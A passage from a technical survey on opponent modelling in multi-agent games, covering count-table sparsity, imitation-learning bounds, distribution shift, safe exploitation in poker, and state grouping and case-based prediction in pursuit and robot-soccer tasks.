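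The observations in a chase are not independent, because each position is at most one step from the last. Pananjady and colleagues use a "sticky" sequence to show how inaccurate this can make the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose that play stays in the same state 90% of the time and otherwise jumps to one of 10,000 states at random. After 1,000 steps it will have reached only about 100 states, so the missing mass is about 99%. However, a state appears exactly once only if play jumps into it and out again on the next step, so the Good-Turing estimate is around 1%, which would wrongly imply that play had reached nearly every state.

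One remedy is to compare each observation only with those more than a set number of steps away. The error of the corrected estimate depends on the sequence's length and on how many steps it takes for the starting state to stop mattering, but not on the number of states.

Any such estimate also assumes that states will come up as often in the future as they did in the past. This assumption is reasonable for a sequence that keeps following the same rules, but weak in a game where either player can change its behaviour.

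### Rows with only a few visits

Counts can still mislead after a state's first visit, unless the opponent always acts the same way there. After 1,000 observations spread uniformly at random, roughly 950 of the 10,000 rows contain at least one observation, and about 905 of those contain exactly one. In each of these 905 rows, the plain formula predicts the observed action with certainty. If the opponent was choosing between two actions with equal probability, each of those predictions is 50 percentage points too high.

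With 100,000 observations, the average row has ten visits, and the chance that the next state is new falls to about 0.005%. Coverage is then practically complete, but after ten visits the estimated probability of an action that the opponent takes half the time is still typically off by about 16 percentage points. Reducing that error to 5 points would take a million observations in total. A modelling agent therefore needs far more data to estimate a randomising opponent's probabilities accurately than to visit every state once.

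### What theory says about learning with a table

The most precise results on this problem come from imitation learning, in which a learner tries to match an expert's performance by learning from demonstrations. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, fits a policy to the expert's observed actions. Rajaraman and colleagues analyse a version for experts who may randomise. The learner uses the expert's action frequencies in states the demonstrations cover and picks actions at random elsewhere. This is the count table with its usual default, except that the learner uses the probabilities to act, while a modelling agent would use them to predict.

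The main bound starts from the missing mass. If a state comes up with probability q at a given time step, all N demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − q)^N, so the state contributes q(1 − q)^N to the missing mass. This product is largest when q is about 1/N, and it never exceeds 1/(eN). Very common states contribute little because some demonstration will have covered them, and very rare states contribute little because they hardly ever come up. Summed over all |S| states, the missing mass is at most |S|/(eN).

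The learner can reach a state that the demonstrations missed at any of the H steps in an episode, so the probability that it does so during the episode is at most of the order of |S|H/N. In the worst case it never recovers and loses the reward from the remaining steps, of which there are at most H. The expected loss is therefore at most of the order of |S|H²/N, with an extra factor of log N if the expert randomises.

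Rajaraman and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on |S|H²/N by more than a constant factor in every game, even if the learner can ask the expert what to do in each state it reaches over N episodes. The proof uses games in which wrong actions in unvisited states lose a lot of reward. For a game with 10,000 states and 20 steps, the bound is 4 million divided by N, so keeping the loss to about 1 out of a maximum reward of 20 could take millions of demonstrations. These are worst-case figures, and the learner needs far fewer demonstrations if play stays within a few hundred states.

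The number of actions does not appear in the bound, because noise in the frequencies does not reduce an imitator's expected reward. This advantage does not carry over to opponent modelling. Suppose the expert goes left 60% of the time in some state, and the learner has seen it there once. A learner that copies the action it saw will go left with probability 60%, just like the expert. A modelling agent that wants to make the same move as its opponent would also choose the one action it had seen, but would match the opponent only 52% of the time, whereas always going left would match it 60% of the time. Sampling error lowers the modelling agent's expected reward because the agent commits fully to a noisy estimate.

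### When the other agent can choose the state

Those bounds assume that the learner faces the same game as the expert and that nobody in it reacts to the learner's weaknesses. This assumption fails when another player has interests of its own. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) considers a mediator that recommends actions to a group of agents, as a navigation app recommends routes to drivers. The mediator learns from an expert's past recommendations. The paper constructs a game in which the learned recommendations match the expert's in every state that the demonstrations visit, and agents who follow them do exactly as well as they did under the expert. If one agent ignores its recommendation, however, play moves to a state that the demonstrations never reached, where the learned recommendations may be bad. The agent's gain from deviating can grow in proportion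 to the length of the game. Even unlimited demonstrations do not help, because the expert's group never visits that state.

*Learning Equilibria from Data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to two players with opposite interests. The demonstrations come from a Nash equilibrium, and the learner fits a count table to each player. The error is the two players' combined gain if each switched to a best response against the learned policies. The bound on this error has two parts. One is the sampling error, which grows with the square root of the number of states times the number of actions and shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations. The other is a coverage coefficient. For each state, it divides how often the state occurs when one player switches to its best response by how often the state occurs in the demonstrations, and it takes the largest ratio.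 A state that comes up 20% of the time after the switch and 1% of the time in the data has a ratio of 20. If that state never appeared in the data, the ratio would be infinite and the bound useless.

A better proof would not remove this failure. For any method that learns from a fixed set of demonstrations, Freihaut and colleagues construct a game with an infinite coefficient in which the error stays large however many demonstrations there are, even if the learner knows the rules perfectly. In their simulations, behaviour cloning failed in such a game, while a method that could ask the expert about new states as it explored kept reducing the error. When the coefficient was finite, behaviour cloning could be more efficient than that method.

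*Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much the same group, reduces the problem to a game with three states. Play starts in the first, and the second player decides whether to move to the second or the third. Nothing is at stake in the first two. In the third, the players face a small matching game that the first player wins on average if it plays well, so the second player avoids that state when it expects competent play. The demonstrations therefore contain no play in the third state. A learner that copies the first player has no data on how to play there, and a second player that knows this can move there and win. The paper calls this deviation irrational because it would lose against the original expert, but it works against the copy.

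A modelling agent faces the same difficulty because its record covers only the situations that came up while it was watching, and either player can bring about different ones. An opponent may steer play into an empty part of the table on purpose, and the modelling agent may do it by accident when it improves its own policy. Suppose the chaser always started on the left during training and never got level with the runner. Even after a million moves, it could have visited at most 4,500 of the 10,000 position pairs, those in which it is in a column to the runner's left. If it later learns to cut the runner off from the other side, every prediction it needs there will be a default.

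### Small games that come round again

These limits may matter little in small simulated games. Agents with count tables did well in the soccer and foraging tests, and Rajaraman and colleagues' bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. A computer can simulate 100,000 moves of the chaser and the runner very quickly, and if those moves spread over the whole grid, the table will hold a correct prediction for almost every state. A count table is then enough against this runner, because it follows one fixed rule.

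The reply depends on playing the same opponent for a long time. Southey and colleagues note that a poker match against a human may last only two or three hundred hands, while Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁸ states. Some situations, such as the first bet, recur in every hand, but the opponent can be dealt any of 1,326 two-card starting hands. Even if the agent saw the opponent's cards in all of 300 hands, there would be about an 80% chance that the opponent's next starting hand was one the agent had not seen. In practice the agent sees the cards in fewer hands, because players who fold do not show them.

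If the opponent is learning, the table may never fill, even in an unlimited match. A modelling agent that keeps only its last 1,000 observations, to track the changes, can never have more than 1,000 rows in its table. If play is spread evenly over the grid, the chance that the next state has no usable record stays at about 90% however long training lasts. A longer window would fill more of the table, but with observations of a policy that the opponent has since abandoned.

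Play may not reach every state even when a game has few of them. In the three-state game, the third row of the count table stays empty for as long as the second player has reason to fear a competent reply.

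## How a default prediction leads to bad decisions, and how agents limit the damage

An empty row in the count table does harm only when the agent acts on the default prediction it returns. In Uther and Veloso's example of joint-action values, the agent's move 1 is worth 500, 150 or 375, depending on whether the opponent plays A, B or C, and its move 2 is worth 175, 450 or 200. In an unvisited state, the table gives each of the opponent's moves a probability of one third. Move 1 then looks worth 341.7 and move 2 only 275, so the agent plays move 1. If the opponent in fact plays B 80% of the time in this state, and A and C 10% each, move 1 earns 207.5 on average, where move 2 would have earned 397.5.

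The same default would be harmless against many other opponents. If A and C are equally likely, move 2 is better only when the opponent plays B more than 45% of the time, so below that figure the agent makes the right choice by luck. When the default does cause a mistake, a single visit often corrects it. With one pseudocount per move, seeing B once raises its predicted probability to 50%, and the agent switches to move 2. But there is a 20% chance that the opponent plays A or C on that visit, and then the agent stays with move 1.

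An agent with no opponent model would have done better on the first visit. With these values, minimax-Q plays a cautious mixture that earns about 297 against this opponent, 90 more than the best response to the default prediction. Equal probabilities are a specific assumption about the opponent, and a best response relies entirely on it.

### How the error reaches earlier states

In joint-action learning, the mistake also affects the values of states that lead to the unvisited one, because it enters their update target. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, that target is 0.9 × 341.7 = 307.5. This is too high if the agent goes on to play move 1, since the discounted value of the next state is then 0.9 × 207.5 = 186.8, but too low if the agent learns to play move 2, which would raise that value to 357.8.

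If another route is worth 250, the agent enters the new state, probably sees the opponent play B, and corrects its prediction. If the other route is worth 330, the agent avoids the new state and never makes the observation that would correct its prediction, unless a random exploratory move takes it there. Underestimates of a state's value can therefore last longer than overestimates, which the agent tends to correct by visiting the state.

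These calculations assume that the agent already knows the joint-action values of a state it has never visited. In a fully tabular learner those values are still zero, so even a perfect prediction would not help on the first visit. The opponent model's failure is clearest when the values come from elsewhere, such as earlier training against other opponents or a neural network that generalises across states.

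They can also come from a planner, which uses the rules of the game to work out where each action leads. *Opponent Awareness at all levels of the Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Stack* (Hernandez, 2022) puts opponent models inside Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many possible continuations, and reports that the combination learns from less data. Such a planner can estimate values for states it has never seen, but they are only as good as its predictions of the opponent's replies.

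Suppose the chaser plans in this way with an empty count table. It starts in the bottom left corner, with the runner four columns to the right and four rows up. If the runner were equally likely to take any action, going right and going up would be equally good first moves, because the layout is symmetrical. Against the real runner, going up first is better. If the chaser climbs to the runner's row and then walks right, it catches the runner in 13 steps. If it walks right to the runner's column and then climbs, the runner has time to reach the top right corner, and the catch takes 18 steps. With γ = 0.9, the return falls from 0.28 to 0.17.

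### When a good response leads away from the data

An agent collects observations while playing one way, then uses them to play another way. This changes which states occur (state-distribution shift), so the model has to predict in states unlike those it was fitted to.

The runner used so far would hide the effect, because it flees from any distance and soon ends up against a wall or in a corner whatever the chaser does. Suppose instead that it flees only when the chaser is within three steps and otherwise moves at random. A wandering chaser then sees it mostly in the open. The chaser can catch it only when it is trapped, either in a corner or against a wall with the chaser straight in front of it. The runner is trapped with the chaser one to three steps away in only 132 of the 10,000 states, but a chaser that pursues well passes through these states at the end of every chase. If both agents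 wandered evenly over the grid, those states would supply 1.3% of the record, and a model that was wrong only in those states would be right 98.7% of the time on such data.

Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues studied this in a pursuit game with an evader of unknown type (*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, 2026). They trained one response for each type of evader and a classifier that guesses the type from the history so far. In one version, they trained the classifier on games in which the pursuers used a single response throughout. During play, its guesses made the pursuers switch responses in the middle of a game, which produced histories it had not been trained on. Collecting the training data from games in which the classifier's own guesses determined the responses improved both its accuracy and the pursuers' return.

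A selector trained directly on reward earned more than either classifier, and it often chose a response other than the one built for the evader it faced. Kalanther and colleagues point out that the shift also harms the responses. A response can be poor in positions that arise only from switching, even when the classifier has identified the evader correctly, so more accurate prediction would not fix this.

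Another remedy is to train the agent on the situations it will face. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) does this by adding a small share of games with the partners the agent will meet at evaluation. This is possible only when the designer knows those partners in advance. An agent that meets an unfamiliar player will probably make some bad predictions, and the alternative is to limit the damage they cause.

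### Best responses to observed frequencies in poker

Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in poker, where an information set takes the place of a state. A poker program knows the rules, so it can calculate a best response directly from its opponent model. This means partly trained values don't obscure the model's effect on decisions. The full game is too large for this calculation, so programs use a smaller version that treats similar hands as identical.

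In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) built count tables for seven poker programs, typically from five million observed hands each. Where a table had no observations, the default prediction was that the opponent would call (match the current bet). They then calculated a best response to each model and played it against all seven programs and an approximate equilibrium strategy.

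Johanson and colleagues compared these best responses with a more cautious method, the restricted Nash response. It solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play as it likes. With p = 0 the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model. Values in between limit the strategy's exploitability, which is how much worse it does than an equilibrium strategy when the opponent replies perfectly. They proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model than the restricted Nash response.

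The table gives winnings in millibets per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of the bet size used in the early rounds. A player who folds every hand loses 750. The restricted responses have an exploitability of about 100 in the smaller version of the game.

| Target program | Equilibrium strategy against target | Best response against target | Restricted response against target | Best response, average over all eight | Restricted response, average over all eight |
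|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | 2 | 54 |

The best response to A60 wins 2,170 from A60 but loses an average of 472 to the other seven opponents. A60 is a poor program that loses 93 to the equilibrium strategy, yet it beats every best response built for a different program. Small errors in the model also reduce winnings. S1239 and S1399 differ only in how long the algorithm that produced them ran, but the best response to S1399 wins 75 from S1239, 30% less than the best response to S1239 does. The restricted response to S1399 wins 105 from S1239, compared with 111 for the restricted response to S1239.

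The equilibrium strategy averages 56 over the eight opponents, and four of the seven restricted responses narrowly beat that average. They do so by winning more from the target while losing little to the other opponents. They still miss most of the winnings available against A60 and A80.

These results show what happens when the model describes the wrong opponent, but they do not isolate the effect of the default. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) did isolate it, by varying the amount of data. The opponent, modelled on an over-aggressive program called Orange, could lose at most 28 millibets per game to any strategy in the smaller version of poker. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the restricted response both more exploitable and less profitable against the real opponent, so it did worse than an equilibrium strategy that ignored the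 data. With so little data, the default action, calling, fills much of the model, and the response exploits a habit the opponent does not have. Other defaults had done far worse than calling.

The source of the data mattered as much as the quantity. One million games between the opponent and a simple program that never folds, and calls or raises with equal probability, produced a useful model, while the same number of games of the opponent playing itself produced one that was no use for exploiting it. Self-play data are accurate for the situations the opponent normally reaches, but a response that tries to exploit the opponent leads to other situations, where the model uses its default prediction.

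### Trust that grows with the number of observations

With a single p, an agent trusts its model equally in a situation seen 10,000 times and in one never seen. Johanson and Bowling gave each information set its own p, based on its number of observations, n. One version sets p to n/(s + n) times a maximum chosen by the designer. With s = 1 and a maximum of 1, trust is 0 with no observations, 50% after one, 91% after ten and 99% after 100. With zero trust, the opponent may do anything, so the agent plans for the worst case there and no longer needs a default prediction.

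The payoff example shows the effect if we treat it as a complete game. With no observations, the agent plays the cautious mixture and earns about 297 against the opponent that favours B. Suppose it then sees B once. The modified opponent must now play B half the time, so the agent plays move 2 five times in six and earns about 366. A best response to the single observation would always play move 2 and earn 397.5. The guaranteed minimum is 292 for the cautious mixture, 229 for the partly trusting one and 175 for the best response. Partial trust does not protect against an unlucky sample, however. If the opponent had played A on that first visit, the agent would have followed the same rule, played move 1 every time and earned 207.5.

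In the poker tests, a version that gave the model its maximum weight after one observation did worse against the real opponent as that maximum rose, even though it used no default. Part of the damage therefore comes from rows with very few visits. Versions that waited for ten observations or raised trust gradually avoided this problem. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, they won barely more than the equilibrium strategy, but they were also only slightly more exploitable, as long as the maximum stayed below 1. They could even use the self-play data, although data from the program that never folds worked better.

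Johanson and Bowling also give the n/(s + n) rule a Bayesian interpretation. The rule gives the best strategy for an agent that considers all independent Dirichlet priors worth at most s observations per information set, does not know which one to use, and prepares for the worst one.

### Starting from an equilibrium strategy

*Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) uses a better default, an approximate equilibrium calculated before the match. Its program behaves as though it had already seen the opponent follow this equilibrium five times in every betting situation. The predicted probability of an action is (5p* + c) / (5 + n), where p* is its equilibrium probability, c is how often the opponent has taken it in that situation, and n is the number of observations in that situation. The program does not see the opponent's cards,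 so it also has to guess which hands the opponent plays each way. If the equilibrium strategy is to raise with half of all hands and the opponent raises only 30% of the time, the program assumes that the opponent is raising with roughly its best 30% of hands.

The program played equilibrium for the first 1,000 hands of each 3,000-hand match and then recalculated its model and best response every 50 hands. Against three entrants in annual computer poker competitions, it won 0.81, 1.16 and 1.05 small bets per hand, while an equilibrium program that never adapted won 0.64, 0.67 and 0.55. Ganzfried and Sandholm chose these entrants because they had performed worst in their competitions, so the gains are probably close to the largest the method can produce. Ganzfried and Sandholm warn that strong opponents could exploit the program significantly.

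The adaptive program's win rate against two opponents fell for several hundred hands after it began to adapt. Ganzfried and Sandholm trace this to situations that equilibrium play had rarely reached during the first 1,000 hands. In hand 1,006, against a program that always raises, the adaptive program held a very weak hand on the last round of betting. It correctly inferred from its record that the opponent could also be weak. But it had hardly any observations of how the opponent responded to raises at that point, so it relied on the equilibrium prior, in which weak hands fold. It kept raising to force a fold, the opponent kept raising back, and the adaptive program lost a lot of money.

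If the equilibrium folds 60% of the time in such a spot and the opponent never folds, the formula predicts a 60% chance of a fold at first, 30% after five observations and 3% after 100. A sensible prior loses influence quickly once data arrive, but the agent has to give up reward to collect those data.

Expecting the opponent to play well also does not make an agent's own play safe. An agent that expects a rock-paper-scissors opponent to play at equilibrium, and breaks ties in a fixed order, will play rock every round and always lose to an opponent who plays paper. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports the same effect in Leduc hold'em. A strategy that played the best response to the model half the time and the equilibrium otherwise had an exploitability of 2.04 chips per hand, compared with 0.15 for a restricted response to the same model with p = 0.5.

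### Checking the worst case before acting

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) notes that, in small two-player zero-sum games, algorithms have succeeded in exploiting opponents while guaranteeing the value of the game, meaning what equilibrium play would earn. Ganzfried and Sandholm's 2011 claim that an agent cannot leave equilibrium to exploit an opponent and keep this guarantee was therefore too strong. Such an algorithm can risk what the opponent has given away through mistakes that lose money on average. It cannot safely risk all its past winnings, because they may have come from luck against an opponent that was playing equilibrium. These algorithms usually need an exact equilibrium in advance, which is out of reach for large poker games.

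Li and Huang instead allow a loss up to a fixed limit. Their program groups similar information sets and keeps a confidence interval for how often the opponent takes each action in each group. It treats an action as a weakness only if the whole interval lies more than ten percentage points from the equilibrium frequency, and even then it assumes the smallest deviation the interval allows. It calculates restricted responses for rising values of p. Before playing a response, it works out exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against that response, and discards it if the amount exceeds 0.15 chips per hand. An error in the opponent model can therefore eliminate the program's gain but cannot raise its expected loss above the limit.

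In a test of this, an opponent recalculated its perfect reply whenever the program changed strategy. The program's worst expected loss on any hand was 0.06 chips. Without the budget, the same system lost an average of 1.79 chips per hand.

The exact check takes about three milliseconds in Leduc hold'em, but it must search the whole game, which would be impossible in full Texas Hold'em. In *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies*, Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2024) calculate responses during play by looking only a limited number of moves ahead, and a setting controls how cautious the responses are. They report better results than earlier methods against Slumbot, a poker program.

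Old observations become misleading when an opponent changes its habits. The agent in *SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a fixed strategy and has a limited allowance for departing from it during a session. It gives more weight to the opponent's history as observations accumulate, and returns to the fixed strategy if recent behaviour differs too much from earlier behaviour or the allowance runs out. In Leduc hold'em, this raised the average result against weak opponents by 0.072 and lowered it by 0.013 against the opponent where the agent did worst. However, the agent could use up its allowance on a small weakness and have none left for a large one. A version that estimated the future value of the allowance exploited 78% of the large opportunities that came late in a session, compared with 63% for a version that did not.

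A program can also learn caution from varied opponents. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against a diverse pool of weak players. The agent won more from weak players inside and outside the pool without doing worse against equilibrium players. The result against equilibrium players is weaker evidence of safety than a worst-case check, because an equilibrium player does not look for the agent's mistakes.

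### What safety costs

These fallbacks all suit games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. But in a cooperative game, an agent that doesn't know what its partner will do can be wrong to prepare for the worst. In Boutilier's coordination game, where both agents must pick the same side, an agent that assumes a hostile partner will choose at random and fail to match its partner half the time, even if the partner always goes left. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini study games where the players' interests may partly coincide, and let the agent weigh its confidence in a prediction against the risk it will tolerate.

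Even in poker, an agent can miss most of the available gain. Li and Huang tested their program on 24 opponents with built-in weaknesses, over matches of 800 hands. It won 0.21 chips per hand more than equilibrium play, while a player with perfect knowledge of each opponent would have won 1.17 more. A simpler rule, which waited for proof of profit and then switched to a full best response, won 0.03 more.

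Much of the shortfall comes from the time needed to confirm that a weakness is real. If an opponent takes an action 28% of the time where equilibrium play would take it 10% of the time, detecting the difference takes about 1,000 observations, but 800 hands supply only tens of observations for each group of situations. Of 12 opponents whose errors were spread thinly over many decisions, the program began to exploit one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In a larger version of the game, three opponents played perfectly except for a blunder in one rarely reached situation. A perfect response would have won at least 1.30 chips per hand from each. The program never saw that situation often enough to confirm the blunder, so it kept to equilibrium play and won nothing extra.

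## Sharing observations between similar states through chosen features

The poker programs limited the damage from situations they had not seen by playing cautiously there. An agent can also try to better predict the opponent's actions in those situations from what the opponent did in similar ones. This requires a way to judge which states are similar, which in the methods below comes mostly from a designer, who chooses features, groups or a measure of distance.

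### One update rule for tables and their successors

Suppose a designer describes each state s by a list of feature values, f(s). A softmax model keeps one weight per feature for each of the opponent's actions. An action's score in a state is the sum of the feature values multiplied by that action's weights, which mathematicians write as a dot product, θ_a · f(s). The model turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

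p(a | s) = exp(θ_a · f(s)) / Σ exp(θ_b · f(s)), where the sum runs over all the opponent's actions b.

When the opponent takes action a in state s, the modelling agent moves the weights a little in the direction that raises the log-probability of that action fastest. With a step of size h, the weights for action a change by h (1 − p(a | s)) f(s). The score of the same action in any other state s′ therefore changes by

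h (1 − p(a | s)) f(s) · f(s′).

Because of the factor 1 − p(a | s), an unexpected action moves the scores more than an expected one. The dot product f(s) · f(s′) sets how much of that movement carries over to s′.

In a count table each state has its own feature, so the feature vectors of any two different states have a dot product of 0. If each feature instead marks a class of states, the dot product is 1 for two states in the same class and 0 otherwise. Fitting the model then amounts to counting actions per class.

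Two states can also share only some of their features. Suppose the chaser describes positions with two yes/no features, "I am to the runner's left" and "I am below the runner". All the weights start at zero, so the model gives each of the runner's five actions a probability of 20%. The chaser sees the runner step right while both features are true, and updates the weights with one gradient step of size 1. The probability of "right" rises to 65% in states where both features are true and to 40% where only one is, and stays at 20% where neither is.

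The rule applies even when the opponent behaves differently in the two states. In this example, the probability also rises to 65% in states where the runner stands against the right-hand wall, although the runner never steps right there.

### Grouping the chaser's 10,000 states

The chaser can group its 10,000 position pairs by the runner's relative offset, such as "three columns to the right and two rows up", which gives 19 × 19 = 361 classes. It can also form just nine classes by recording only the signs of the offset, which show whether the runner is to the left, to the right or in the same column, and whether it is above, below or in the same row.

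The table compares these groupings for observations drawn uniformly and independently from all position pairs. The last column gives the number of states where the runner's action differs from the most frequent action in the state's class.

| How the chaser groups position pairs | Classes | Chance that the next case is new after 40 observations | The same after 1,000 | Top prediction wrong, with unlimited data |
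|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair on its own | 10,000 | 99.6% | 90.5% | 0% |
| Relative offset | 361 | 84% | 7% | 18% |
| Signs of the offset | 9 | 4% | under 0.001% | 20% |
| Signs, and whether a wall blocks each step away | 25 | 16% | 0.001% | 0% |

After 1,000 observations, counting by offset cuts the chance of a new case (the missing mass) from about 90% to about 7%. Counting by signs nearly eliminates it, but the top prediction is then wrong in about one state in five. For example, when the chaser is to the left and below, the runner steps right in 80% of the states, steps up in 16% and stays still in 4%, depending on the walls, which the signs do not show. Counting by offset has nearly the same fault, because a runner three columns from the chaser may be in the open or against a wall.

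Adding features for blocked moves fixes this. A yes/no feature for whether a wall blocks the horizontal step away brings the number of classes to 15 and reduces the error to 5%. A second feature for the vertical step gives 25 classes, and the runner always takes the same action within each class. After 40 observations, a chaser that keeps counts for these 25 classes and guesses at random in unseen ones predicts the next move correctly about 87% of the time. With a separate row for every position pair, it would be right about 20% of the time, barely better than guessing.

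Of course, the "blocked" features work so well because whoever chose them knew the runner's rule.

### Too few observations or wrongly merged states

Finer classes contain fewer observations each, and coarser ones are more likely to merge states in which the opponent acts differently. More data fixes the shortage of observations but not the errors from merging. The nine-class table reaches its ceiling of 80% almost at once, while the full count table starts near 20% and keeps improving, drawing level after about 14,000 observations. Until then, the nine-class table predicts better even though it is wrong about the runner.

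The prediction of a merged class also depends on which of its states play has visited, a weakness that a separate row for each state does not share. Suppose the chaser wanders for 1,000 moves. The class "chaser to the left and below" receives about 200 observations, roughly 160 of them steps to the right and 32 steps up. If the chaser then learns to pin the runner against the right-hand wall, the runner will step up nearly every time. It takes about 130 such observations for "up" to become the class's top prediction, and by then the prediction is wrong in the open field. State-distribution shift therefore harms a merged table even in classes with hundreds of observations.

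The chaser also cannot detect the mistake from the counts in a merged class, because a runner that chose at random, moving right 80% of the time, moving up 16% and staying 4%, would produce the same totals. To detect it, the chaser would have to compare moves made in the same position, but with 1,000 observations spread over 10,000 pairs, it has seen only about 47 positions more than once.

### Coarser and coarser groups in poker

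Poker researchers met this trade-off early, because a match against a person is short. *Game-Tree Search with Adaptation in Stochastic Imperfect-Information Games* (Billings, Davidson and colleagues, 2006) describes Vexbot, a program for two-player Texas hold'em. Vexbot computes the expected value of folding, calling and raising by searching every way the betting could continue. At each of the opponent's decisions, it uses how often the opponent has taken each action after the same sequence of bets. At a showdown, where the players reveal their cards, it uses a histogram of the hand strengths the opponent has shown after that sequence.

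Each player has 6,561 betting sequences that end in a showdown, most of them rare. The histograms might take thousands of hands to become reliable, and by then the opponent could have changed its style. Billings and colleagues therefore group the sequences at several levels. One grouping combines all sequences in which the opponent made the same number of bets and raises, whatever the stage of the hand. Another uses the total number of raises by both players and has only nine classes. They found that the extra data in such a broad class often mattered more than the weaker resemblance between its hands.

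Vexbot combines data from several levels of grouping. It gives the exact sequence a weight of 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of observations, then gives the next coarser group a share of the remaining weight by the same formula, and so on. In the paper's example, there are 5 observations of the exact sequence, 20 in the next group and 75 in the one after that. The exact sequence gets a weight of 23%, the next group about 50% and the third about 27%, which leaves less than 1% for the broadest group. If Vexbot has no observations of the exact sequence, that sequence's weight is 0 and the prediction comes entirely from the groups. If those are empty too, it uses default data, which later versions derived from rational play by both sides.

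Grouping gives wrong estimates when the opponent acts for different reasons within a group. For example, a player may raise early in a hand with almost any cards, but late only with excellent ones. If both raises fall into the same group, Vexbot will overestimate the strength of the player's cards after an early raise and underestimate it after a late one, until it has seen the exact sequences often enough to outweigh the group's data.

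In matches of at least 40,000 hands, Vexbot beat all six of its computer opponents. It won 2.98 small bets per hand from a program that always raises, while Sparbot, a program built to approximate an equilibrium, won 1.35 from the same program. Against Sparbot, Vexbot won 0.05, usually after several thousand hands of learning, and a later version won 0.145. Billings and colleagues compared whole programs and did not test Vexbot with the groupings switched off, so we can't tell from these results how much of the gain came from sharing observations and how much from the search.

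### Predicting from similar stored cases

Grouping states into classes shares observations fully between quite different states in the same class, but not at all between nearly identical states in different classes. Case-based methods avoid this by storing each observed state with the action the opponent took there and weighting the stored cases by their similarity to the current state.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, give a compact version for agents that must work with strangers. A designer supplies a distance d between states and a radius r. The similarity of two states is

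g(s, s′) = max(0, 1 − d(s, s′) / r),

which is 1 for identical states and falls to 0 at distance r. The predicted probability of action a at time t is

p(a) = η Σ w(t − τ) g(s_t, s_τ), where the sum runs over the earlier time steps τ at which the opponent took action a.

The weight w can favour recent observations, and η scales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If no stored case lies within the radius, the model assigns equal probability to every action.

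Suppose the radius is 4 and three stored cases lie within it. The runner stepped right in the cases at distances 1 and 2, and up in the case at distance 3. The similarities are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so with equal time weights the model predicts "right" with probability 1.25/1.5, or 83%, and "up" with 17%. A very small radius turns the method back into a count table, and a very large one makes it predict the opponent's overall action frequencies in every state.

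The choice of distance matters more than the formula. In the chase, the obvious distance is the sum of the differences between the four coordinates. If the runner is in the middle of the grid and the chaser moves from the cell on the runner's left to the cell on its right, the distance between the two states is only 2, yet the runner flees in opposite directions. If both agents instead move three columns and three rows across the open field, the distance is 12, yet the runner does exactly the same thing. A distance based on the agents' relative offset would fix the second problem but not the first.

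Albrecht and Ramamoorthy tested four distances between states in level-based foraging games with two players and five items on an 8 by 8 grid. The model used only the nine most recent time steps. One distance treated any two different states as unrelated, which reproduces the count table. Another treated states as the same if the other player stood in the same cell and the same items remained, wherever the modelling agent was. The other two gave partial credit for nearby positions and similar surroundings.

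Only the rule that ignored the modelling agent's own position came close to earning as much reward per time step as an agent that knew exactly how its partner behaved. The graded distances did worse, though they look much more sensible. A memory of nine steps gives the partner few chances to return to a cell, so the successful rule probably helped most when the partner stood still, for example while waiting beside an item it could not lift alone. The agents finished the task 86% of the time whichever distance they used.

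Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also suggest giving the agent several distance measures and using the opponent's actions to find which one predicts best. In a larger game, however, adding such models to an agent that already had a list of plausible behaviours brought no significant improvement, because the behaviours the models could learn resembled those on the list.

### When no state ever repeats

In games with continuous positions, a count table is useless because the agent almost never meets the same state twice. Gabel and Godehardt, in *I Know What You're Doing*, predict the next move of a dribbling player in simulated robot soccer. The possible moves are a dash or a kick, each with a power and a direction. Earlier researchers had considered predicting actions at this level infeasible in robot soccer.

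The method represents each situation by four numbers, the position and velocity the ball would have relative to the player one step later if the player did nothing. It chooses between dash and kick by majority vote among the three most similar stored situations. The full state includes the positions and velocities of 22 players and the ball, so reducing it to four numbers is a strong assumption about what a dribbler attends to.

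Gabel and Godehardt compared this case-based method with a baseline that always predicts the player's more common action. Averaged over players from five leading teams, the baseline was wrong 26% of the time, while the case-based method was wrong 17% of the time with 100 stored cases and 11% with about 1,500. Collecting the larger set took 2,000 of the 6,000 time steps in a match. The hardest player to predict mixed dashes and kicks most evenly. The error for this player fell from 38.5% with the baseline to 28.3% with 100 cases and 14.5% with about 1,500.

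These players dribbled undisturbed. Gabel and Godehardt want to use the predictions in duels, where their own player tries to take the ball, and they expect a dribbler under attack to behave differently and turn much more often. Their model has no feature for the attacker and leaves out turning. It would still return a confident prediction in a duel, because the ball's position and velocity could closely match those in a stored case.

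### Learning which differences matter

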